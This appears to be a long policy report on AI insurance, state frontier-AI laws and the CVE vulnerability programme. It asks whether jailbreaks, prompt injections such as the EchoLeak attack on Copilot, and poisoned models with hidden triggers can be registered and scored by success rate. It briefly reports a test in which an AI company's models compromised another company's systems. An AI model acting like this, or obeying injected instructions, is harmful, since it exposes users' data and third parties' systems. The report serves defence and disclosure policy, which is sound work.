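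Trout also acknowledges that, under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer can reduce claims by keeping ordinary industry practice undemanding. A company that follows ordinary practice generally avoids liability under such a rule, so a higher standard would make more of the insurer's customers liable. Strict liability removes this incentive by making developers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, and Trout thinks it would work better with compulsory insurance.

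Nobody has shown that an insurer could price such a policy accurately, either. Trout concedes to Schwarcz and Wolff that premiums might depend mainly on crude measures such as the scale of a company's operations. He replies that a crude premium would still make it more expensive to deploy risky models widely, even if it did not reward the developer for making each model safer. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks certain protections, even if they don't know exactly what those protections are worth. The reply is reasonable, but crude premiums and refusals of cover fall well short of the finely graded discounts that supporters of a voluntary market hope for.

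### Direct duties in late 2026

American states have so far preferred disclosure to compulsory insurance. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they have adopted. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that focused on liability. Schwarcz and Wolff think California was right to move from liability to disclosure, although they note that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for a disaster with over 50 deaths or losses above $1 billion.

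*New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the trade publication The Paypers, compares the state laws. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. A fine that small is unlikely to persuade a developer to delay a profitable model, so the law's effect depends mostly on how customers, investors and courts respond to the published information.

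Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and could catch problems that self-reporting misses, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an OpenAI security test in the summer of 2026 in which inadequate safeguards led to the company's models compromising another AI company's systems. Developers then looked for similar incidents and quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

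On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed much stronger duties. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of the most advanced work. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began work on a new model or deployed one internally. A federal agency or a licensed outside body would check its work. Evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and auditors would stage cyberattacks to see whether anyone could steal the model.

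The government could also stop a developer from training a model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the evaluators to bank examiners, who work on the bank's premises, and describes the power to block training as close to a licence to train. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait. Amodei would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits, so companies would still have a reason to buy liability insurance. Ball, by contrast, proposes shielding certified developers from claims over misuse.

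David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that suit them and that smaller competitors cannot afford. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning. A large developer with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but Sacks says the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

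The arithmetic behind this is sound. A $5 million audit would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. Anthropic would also benefit if its smaller rivals had to pay. But the objection applies mainly to rules without a size threshold, and New York's law has one. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so their effect on small companies depends largely on whether a law based on them would cover a small model that a business has adapted from a larger one. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, because users can download them and remove their safeguards. A threshold that protects small companies would leave those models outside the rules. Compulsory insurance raises the same problem, and Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a developer's activity.

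### Which duties would produce useful data

Some of these duties would also help a registry or an insurer. Incident reports are the most directly useful because they show what went wrong, but a report to a state agency helps an underwriter only if the agency shares it. Under Amodei's plan, the sensitive details would go only to evaluators or regulators. Audits and government tests could supply the performance results that Trout and colleagues want insurers to use to set prices. Published safety frameworks describe what a developer intends to do, but do not show how often its safeguards fail. A waiting period or a power to block training would produce little data on its own.

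The larger gap is in coverage, because the state laws concentrate on large developers and severe incidents. An email that makes an AI office assistant leak one company's files would probably never be reported under them, yet insurers are most willing to cover losses the size of that leak. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that extends to openly available models and AI agents. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous database at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

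For catastrophes, there are few past losses to report. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the federal government have insurers price the most severe AI risks in advance, as it has long required them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The results would be estimates rather than evidence of how often disasters happen, but producing them would make insurers write down their assumptions, which outsiders could then compare and challenge.

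### Where the three positions part

Supporters of a voluntary market, direct duties or compulsory insurance reach different conclusions but agree on some points. Trout and colleagues, like Schwarcz and Wolff, want mandatory reporting of severe incidents, and all of them accept that cyber insurers lacked good data. They disagree on several factual questions.

The choice between voluntary and compulsory measures depends partly on whether insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones at a cost that competition allows. If two companies with similar revenue but very different test results pay clearly different premiums for AI cover, even when insurers are competing hard for business, the case for a voluntary system becomes much stronger. If premiums mainly follow revenue and industry, Schwarcz and Wolff are right about the incentive.

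It is also unclear whether companies will share records of ordinary failures without a legal duty. Supporters of the insurance market think private data on AI loses its value so quickly that insurers have little reason to hoard it. Schwarcz and Wolff think the fear of lawsuits will keep it private anyway. Counting the AI claims that insurers contribute to a common database with the cause recorded would help settle this.

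The case for compulsory insurance depends on whether a specialist insurer for a few developers could raise enough capital, and whether its inspectors would find dangers that the developers had missed or ignored. If the inspectors found no such dangers, the premium would work like a tax on building advanced models, which a government could collect without creating an insurer.

Direct regulation depends on officials knowing which safeguards to require, or learning quickly from the reports they receive. California's reporting rules took effect less than a year ago and the Illinois audits do not start until 2028, so there is little evidence yet that regulators will learn faster than insurers did.

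## What the CVE system achieved for software

Insurers and regulators would both need a shared record of AI weaknesses. Software security has had a similar record, CVE, since 1999. It gave the industry common names for software flaws, and much of modern patching depends on those names. But the programme has never had the power to make anyone fix a flaw, nor the data needed to estimate a flaw's financial cost.

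### One flaw, many names

In the mid-1990s some web servers came with a sample program called phf, which looked up names in a directory. An attacker could add a few special characters to a query and make the server run any command. The emergency response centre CERT filed the flaw under CA-96.06, the security company ISS called it http-cgi-phf, and other companies used other names. A customer who ran two scanning tools could not easily tell whether both had found the same flaw.

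In January 1999 David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed the list that became CVE. MITRE published it that September with 321 entries, and phf became CVE-1999-0067. An entry contained little more than a number, a short description and references. Companies that sold vulnerability databases could add the number to their records without giving away the analysis they charged for, which made it easier for competitors to agree on the list.

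MITRE still runs the programme with money from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, but other organisations, known as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), now assign most of the CVE numbers. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports more than 530 CNAs. Microsoft covers its own products, for example, and the code-hosting site GitHub covers many open-source projects. Organisations called Roots recruit and supervise groups of CNAs. If no CNA covers a product, a CNA of last resort, usually MITRE, can assign the number.

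Anyone who thinks a record is wrong can challenge it, first with the CNA that published it and then with the Root above. In 2023 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that someone had obtained a CVE number for an old bug in it. The NVD had rated the bug 9.8 out of 10, but Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said it was not a security problem. MITRE kept the record but marked it as disputed, and the NVD cut the score to 3.3. The curl project became a CNA in January 2024, which gave it the right to decide first on later reports about its own code. This control is one of the main reasons for suppliers to join a scheme that publicises their mistakes.

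### One record from reservation to publication

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, about a serious flaw. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Apache, a CNA for its own projects, reserved CVE-2021-44228 on 26 November. The public record for a reserved number contains no details of the flaw, but the people working on a fix can already use the number to refer to the problem.

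Apache published the record on 10 December, a day after working attack code appeared online. The record listed the affected versions and pointed to a fixed one. The NVD then added the maximum severity score of 10 and a machine-readable list of affected products. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 10 December and gave federal civilian agencies until 24 December to deal with it. The first fix was incomplete, so Apache published a second record, CVE-2021-45046, four days after the first.

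Thousands of products contained Log4j, often without their users' knowledge, so a common number for its flaw was especially useful. Each supplier could state whether CVE-2021-44228 affected its product, and customers knew that all the statements concerned the same flaw. Scanning tools could also look for the flaw by comparing the software on a company's machines with the product list attached to the record.

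However, the record did not oblige anyone to install the update. The two-week deadline came from a separate government directive and applied only to federal civilian agencies. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

CVE records also have no field for victims or losses. An insurer could use the CVE number to ask whether a customer had updated Log4j, but would have to look elsewhere to find out how much the flaw had cost companies that hadn't.

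### Disclosure and the speed of patching

Public disclosure seems to make suppliers release patches faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied flaws recorded by CERT and the website SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a supplier nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a supplier had a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any day while the flaw was secret, disclosure would raise that to about 5% and cut the average wait from 50 days to 20.

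The study measured the effect of publishing a flaw, which someone can do without giving it a CVE number. CVE probably adds to the pressure on suppliers by letting customers track an unfixed flaw and ask about it, but the study didn't measure how much. It also covered only when suppliers release patches, which customers still have to install.

Customers are slow to fix flaws even when attackers are already using them. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a KEV-listed flaw, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Vulnerabilities Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026) reported a shorter but still considerable delay. The listing may not have caused all of the difference in repair times between listed and unlisted flaws, because companies would have heard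 about many of the attacks on listed flaws anyway.

The findings on disclosure are encouraging for an AI registry only where the developer can make a fix. Publicity can push a supplier to produce a patch it has put off, but only if someone knows how to write it.

### Dependence on one sponsor

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, that its government contract would expire the next day. The government had awarded about $40 million under the contract the year before, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Existing entries would stay online, but MITRE would stop adding new ones. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA used an option in the contract late that night to keep the service running. The extension lasted 11 months.

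The scare started a dispute over who should own the list. Several board members set up a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme with support from many governments and companies. In September 2025 CISA replied that it should keep the lead, arguing that private owners would face a conflict of interest because software companies can lose money when they disclose flaws.

Board members told The Record that the US government was only one of about 470 contributors (*Future of CVE Program in limbo as CISA, board members debate path*). Over the previous six months, American taxpayers had paid for about 2,264 records, or 9.6% of the total. The programme depended on the government contract more than that share suggests, because the same money paid for the website and about a dozen analysts. Without them, the other contributors would have had no common list to add to.

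CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract so that it no longer has an imminent expiry date. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) cites sources who say that the programme appears to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said in April 2026 that funding "has never been an issue", which is hard to reconcile with MITRE's 2025 letter.

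The new arrangement looks safer, but the programme still depends on one government, and the board has little means of checking the programme's finances. The minutes of the board's January 2026 meeting record a member's repeated request to see MITRE's contract and the reply that the programme's secretariat could not provide it (CVE Board, 2026).

An AI registry would face the same choice of sponsor, with fewer independent companies to share the cost. If a few large developers paid for it, they would have influence over a list of their own weaknesses. If one government paid, foreign users would depend on its budget. Having several sponsors, with contracts that end in different years, would reduce both problems, particularly if the registry published the contracts. Letting other organizations host copies with the same identifiers would also help. The EU's vulnerability database already uses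 CVE identifiers, so European users would still have a catalogue with familiar identifiers if the American one stopped.

### More records than analysts can handle

CVE coped with growth for years by adding CNAs. The NVD could not do the same because it relied on one team at NIST to analyse every record. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year. But the CVE programme published about 48,000 that year, so the backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing.

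On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now gives priority to flaws in KEV and in software that the federal government uses or classes as critical. The NVD still lists the rest, but NIST doesn't plan to analyse them unless a user asks and it agrees. NIST applied the same policy to its backlog from before March 2026. It also stopped routinely giving its own severity score to records that already had one from a CNA. For many products that CNA is the supplier, so customers no longer routinely get an independent score for flaws in the supplier's own products.

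The change came just before a much larger surge. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November, according to the German news site KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count was 97,664, and both are about double the total for all of 2025. Even if NIST's analysts matched their record output of 2025, they could cover only about 42% of the records VulnCheck counted. Two-fifths of VulnCheck's records had appeared since the end of August, when the vulnerability-tracking website Zero Day Clock put the year's total at 57,883.

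A researcher at VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. According to Cybersecurity Dive, software maintainers received a stream of inaccurate AI-written reports in the first four months of 2026, and mostly valid ones after that. The remaining errors are harder to spot, and a developer at GitHub said it can be quicker to fix a doubtful bug than to investigate it.

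More records do not mean that software has become proportionally more dangerous. The total partly reflects how many organisations can issue identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock, and AI tools are finding flaws that had been in old code for years. VulnCheck says the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, or roughly 1,400 of this year's flaws. If that share is steady, the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the total. But *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that additions to KEV rose only 37% while published vulnerabilities rose 105%. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google researchers counted just 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of the year, against 127 in all of 2025. These groups use different evidence for exploitation, so an insurer's estimate of loss frequency would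 depend heavily on whose list it used.

People inside the programme disagree about whether it can cope. Cerkovnik said in August that it would find a way. Katie Noble, a board member who handles product security at Intel, said, "I don't think it is capable of keeping up at this point."

An AI registry could reach this point much sooner, since software can generate prompts and test them on a model at very little cost. CVE's history suggests letting many organisations issue numbers under common rules. It also suggests deciding from the start which entries deserve expert analysis, because an insurer that relies on a central team's scores will have gaps in its data as soon as the team falls behind.

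### Letting AI companies assign numbers

The CVE Program has responded partly by giving a formal role to companies whose models find many flaws. By August 2026 it had granted OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) for flaws their models discover in certain software made by others. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the terms of the pilot, which runs for six months before a formal review.

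The AI company has to provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. It must also check who is responsible for the product before it assigns a CVE number. If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company cannot assign one. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company has to work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible. Otherwise, it must tell the supplier it can choose a CNA to handle the record. When the supplier is not a CNA, the AI company can assign the number and publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

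Three days is very little time for a volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings, but the 72-hour limit determines who issues the record, not when a patch is due. The AI company must still warn maintainers before it goes public and, where it can, avoid exposing an unfixed flaw. It should also propose a fix when feasible. How well the pilot protects small projects will therefore depend on whether companies wait for patches once they have the right to publish.

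The rules also try to limit trivial records. An AI company should not assign a CVE number to a flaw that attackers could reach only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. This is sensible because a company that sells AI models can use a long list of discoveries as advertising.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. Much of this work belongs to Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to its strongest model for finding vulnerabilities. The dashboard gives these totals for 2 November:

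| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, so the reported flaws are not simply a subset of the reviewed ones. Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. On 22 May they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to figures preserved in a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). The share has doubled since then, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

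VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count, based on Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings but conceals most details until the private disclosure period ends. The ledger marked 217 findings as fixed, only 15 of them since September, and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Over roughly the same period, the number of patches on the dashboard rose from 421 to 629. The dashboard is probably the better guide to how many patches exist, because the ledger's secrecy rules may delay its listing of fixes. Neither total includes flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

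Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. The more than 1,600 duplicates are therefore better evidence of how much sorting a large AI search requires. VulnCheck also points to them as a sign that other researchers are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but the definition doesn't support that reading.

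Some of that sorting falls to maintainers. Stenberg received 45 reports about curl from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could examine, curl's developers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. The outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they count a bug as real even if its maintainer sees no reason to fix it. In its May 2026 update, quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly and that serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported by then, so an average based on completed patches would leave out the slowest cases.

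AI might eventually help with repairs as well. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two models from earlier in 2026 to patch six serious vulnerabilities. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but a maintainer still has to check the patch before releasing it.

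CVE rewards finding flaws much more than fixing them. Researchers get public credit for a CVE number and AI companies can advertise their totals, while the maintainer who fixes the flaw may be an unpaid volunteer. A registry of model weaknesses would need to pay for checking and repair as well as reporting, perhaps by charging organisations that file reports in bulk. It should also publish how long each entry has remained open, because an underwriter would learn more about a developer from that than from the number of flaws outsiders have found.

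## Whether a model weakness can be registered like a software flaw

A registry can show how long an entry has stayed open only if people agree on what the entry describes and what would close it. People agreed on both for Log4j, but a model's tendency to follow hostile instructions is much harder to define.

### What an entry presupposes

Under the CVE Program's rules, a record must identify at least one product that has or might have the vulnerability, using details such as the supplier, version or date. The rules do not require a fix, but two flaws get separate identifiers if the supplier could fix each without fixing the other. A fully useful entry therefore has a clearly defined product, an affected version, a fault others can reproduce, a responsible supplier and a fix.

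Jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoned models meet these conditions to different degrees. An attacker poisons a model by tampering with its training data, often so that the model works normally until it receives a hidden trigger.

| Condition | Jailbreak | Prompt injection into a product | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded product | Often works on several companies' models | One application and whatever it connects to | One file of weights, the numbers a model learns in training |
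| Affected version | Unclear if the developer changes a hosted model without renaming it | A version number for installed software, a date for a hosted service | Exact, since anyone can check whether two files are identical |
| Reproducible fault | Works in some attempts | Works in some attempts, though a leak is easy to verify | Usually, for anyone who knows the trigger |
| Responsible supplier | One developer or several | The application's maker | The publisher, unless someone else altered the copy |
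| Fix | The developer can block known prompts but not every new one | The maker can close a route out, but the model remains susceptible | Users can replace the file |

The poisoned model is most like an ordinary software flaw, and the jailbreak is least like one. The table also leaves out that a jailbreak may have no security impact of the kind CVE covers. A user who persuades a model to explain how to make a poison has not read anyone's data or interrupted any service. CVE's rules also advise against treating the evasion of a detector as a vulnerability, with exceptions such as a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Many safeguards against jailbreaks are detectors, and developers rarely promise that these will catch a particular prompt.

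People disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, quote Google as saying that fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But they also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. A developer could therefore close an entry for one jailbreak while its model remained about as easy to jailbreak as before. A list of individual jailbreaks would grow quickly and give customers little useful information, so an entry would be more useful if it described how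 easy the model is to jailbreak in general.

### Application or model

NVIDIA, a chip company that also publishes AI models, opposes giving CVE identifiers to models in almost all cases. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database. If an attacker extracts secrets from a database with carefully written queries, the database is working as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed on the queries without checking them. NVIDIA argues that a model given hostile text is also working normally, and that the application should have controlled what reached it.

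For any proposed entry, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and remove it. It thinks the answers are nearly always no, because every model is open to the same families of attack.

CVE's rules partly support this position. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functions, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use those functions. If there isn't, they all share one. A company can use a language model securely by removing one part of the lethal trifecta, though it loses some functionality. On that reading, each application with all three parts would get an entry and the model would get none. If no secure use were possible, a single identifier would cover prompt injection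 in every product, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

Susceptibility is a matter of degree, so NVIDIA's question about whether a problem is particular to one model settles less than it seems to. Suppose that, in the same application, one model version follows hidden instructions in 2% of tests and another does so in 20%. The difference comes from the models, and a customer can act on it by choosing the safer one. This is a good reason to record the difference somewhere, though perhaps not in CVE, whose required fields do not include a rate.

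*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that the CVE programme should cover more because it has excluded harmful objects such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets, leaving defenders with blind spots. The paper also argues that new standards will spread fastest through systems that security teams already use.

NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks disagree less than this suggests. NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberate poisoning that plants a reproducible backdoor in a specific set of weights, although it thinks checks on where a model came from will often work better. Since August 2024, CVE's rules have also allowed numbering authorities to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. The companies' remaining disagreement is mainly about attacks that infer what was in a model's training data from its answers. Palo Alto Networks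 says existing programmes should expand to cover a range of risks, including these attacks, while NVIDIA attributes these attacks to the application that allows the queries.

The people who run CVE have found the question difficult too. In January 2025 the programme's AI working group reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey on which AI flaws should get identifiers (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook, and it told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly argue that safety testing concentrates on models and neglects the systems around them.

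The emphasis on applications seems right for leaks like Copilot's, because the data a customer can lose depends on what the assistant can access. It is less convincing for a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions, because there may be very little software around the model that could be at fault.

### What companies register now

Most suppliers' policies make roughly the same distinction. Piao and colleagues examined how 264 AI companies handled vulnerability reports up to August 2025. They found that 36% had no public channel for them and only 18% mentioned AI-specific weaknesses. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, ten accepted reports of it. Of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. These numbers are small, but the companies' reasons for excluding AI weaknesses closely match the conditions for a software entry. They said that a weakness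 had no demonstrable security impact, could not be reproduced consistently or could not be patched.

OpenAI (2025) took a similar position in its CVE policy of 20 November. The company assigns identifiers to flaws in its own products but excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other unsafe model behaviour, which it asks people to report through separate channels. It also generally does not reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers.

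The rule about servers probably exists because customers have nothing to install when OpenAI fixes its own machines. But an identifier can also alert customers that their data might have leaked before the fix, and it gives insurers a specific flaw to ask about. OpenAI's customers mostly reach its models through its servers, so the rule leaves out many of the flaws that could affect them.

Microsoft registers flaws in its hosted assistant, Copilot. It registered the flaw behind EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Copilot, as CVE-2025-32711. The record, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), carries a tag for products that exist only as hosted services and has a dash in place of a version number. According to GCVE, Microsoft registered another hosted Copilot flaw the same way in October 2025. The technology therefore does not prevent OpenAI from doing the same.

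The EchoLeak record describes the flaw in one sentence, as an "Ai command injection" that lets an outsider obtain information over a network. Reddy and Gujral show that the attack was a chain of steps, each defeating a particular safeguard, so Microsoft could stop it by blocking one step. The record covers only that chain, so a customer who read it in 2025 would not have learned how readily Copilot followed hidden instructions. In 2026, researchers found new ways to get information out of the same assistant.

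Software security also has a catalogue of the general kinds of weakness behind individual flaws, called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, CIRCL, describes the class CWE-1427. This class covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot tell the data from the developer's instructions. By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited the class. One of them looks like any other software entry. It lists a flaw in the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix that affected versions up to 2.52.0 and was fixed in version 2.53.0.

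These records show that injection into a product fits the existing system, but 29 is a poor estimate of how common it is. Microsoft filed EchoLeak, the best-known case of prompt injection, under an older, more general class of injection flaws, so an insurer that counted only the records under CWE-1427 would miss it. According to the guidance for CWE-1427, a different class may also suit jailbreaks, or instructions that arrive through untrusted third-party material.

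### One report for many recipients

Researchers can also report AI flaws to developers and to specialist databases, but these do not work well together. For FLARE-AI, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

- Many researchers did not know which reporting channels existed, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.
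- The systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them in incompatible ways.
- Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and often omit details that developers need. Most ask for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter reached it.
- Recipients seldom pass a report on to other companies whose models may have the same flaw.
- Few systems give guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material.

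Four of the 12 systems show how scattered the information is. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects flaws in any company's AI systems and sorts them into security, ethics and performance. The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm, mainly from news reports. MITRE ATLAS, which has the 53-field form, records attacks on AI systems and the tactics behind them. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, takes reports of security vulnerabilities and helps the affected suppliers agree on fixes and publication. Without common categories, an underwriter can't easily match a flaw in AVID with a loss in the AI Incident Database.

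FLARE-AI is meant to connect these systems, not replace them. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs reports of that material to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, so a busy researcher can file a short report, but there is room for more detail in up to 30 fields.

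The form then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. A researcher with a jailbreak that works on four companies' models could write one report instead of four.

Recipients still have to act on the reports they receive. Security researchers tried early versions of the form with real flaws they had found, and Longpre and colleagues used their comments to improve it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the tool's public release in July 2026 connected it to CERT/CC's coordination process, but its success depends on developers choosing to take part.

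FLARE-AI also makes statistical evidence optional. An example report in the paper describes a flaw's prevalence as "uncommon". This may be enough for a developer deciding what to look at first, but an insurer cannot calculate anything from it.

### A rate in place of a fault

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed when someone repeats it exactly. Asking how often the attack works under stated conditions is therefore more useful than asking only whether the flaw is present.

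OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which pays researchers for reports, already screens some attacks by success rate. It accepts attacks in which outside text hijacks a user's agent only if they work at least half the time. That threshold is reasonable for choosing which reports to pay for, but it would be a bad test for inclusion in a registry, because attackers can repeat an attack that usually fails until it works.

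An entry for a model weakness could look like this invented example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AIW-2026-0417 |
| Weakness | Follows instructions hidden in incoming email |
| Model and version | Example-5, as hosted on 2 November 2026 |
| Access route | Developer's programming interface, used by an office assistant that reads mail and files |
| Test conditions | 40 test emails, each tried five times at default settings; a trial succeeds if a planted document leaves the account |
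| Success rate | 14 of 200 trials, or 7% (95% confidence interval: 4% to 11%) |
| Safeguards in force | Developer's input filter on; no human approval for outgoing messages |
| Status | Reduced since the last test, not removed |
| Retest date | 2 February 2027, or after any change to the model or filter |
| Restricted annex | Test emails and full transcripts |

A yes-or-no test could easily miss a weakness that an attacker can exploit in 7% of attempts. Someone who made ten attempts would have a 48% chance of seeing no success (0.93¹⁰) and might honestly report that the model was safe. Even 200 attempts without a success would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The registry therefore can't close the entry after a patch, as a software registry would, and keeps it listed with its latest success rate until the developer withdraws that version of the model.

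Retests also need enough trials to detect an improvement. If the next test found six successes instead of 14, the observed rate would have fallen by more than half, but the developer could not be sure the model had improved. A change at least that large would appear by chance about one time in 15 if the true rate had stayed the same. This calculation assumes that the 200 trials are independent. If all 14 successes came from three of the 40 emails, the result would be much weaker evidence of how the model would handle a new email.

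The rate depends on the test as well as the model. A filter can turn a high rate into a low one, so the entry lists the safeguards in force. Customers can compare two models only if both were tested on the same emails under the same conditions. If those emails became public, a developer could train its model to resist them without making it much safer against others, so the testers would have to keep some of the emails secret and replace them regularly.

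A registry can give insurers the probability that an attack succeeds, which they cannot get from a CVE record. They would still need to know how many attempts to expect and the cost of each success, which a registry cannot supply. At a 7% success rate, a company that receives ten such emails a year should expect 0.7 successful attacks, while one that receives 1,000 should expect 70.

### Publishing a weakness nobody can fix

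Software flaws are usually kept secret until there is a patch. Participants at a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) discussed how this practice would work for AI weaknesses that have no patch. If nobody knows how to fix a weakness, there is no obvious time to disclose it, and publishing the attack method gives attackers a technique that may work for years.

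CVE is poorly suited to flaws that are being kept confidential, because every published record needs a public reference and MITRE doesn't publish records for undisclosed vulnerabilities. OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential until there is a fix or "sufficient mitigation", which could take a long time for a weakness that the company can only make rarer.

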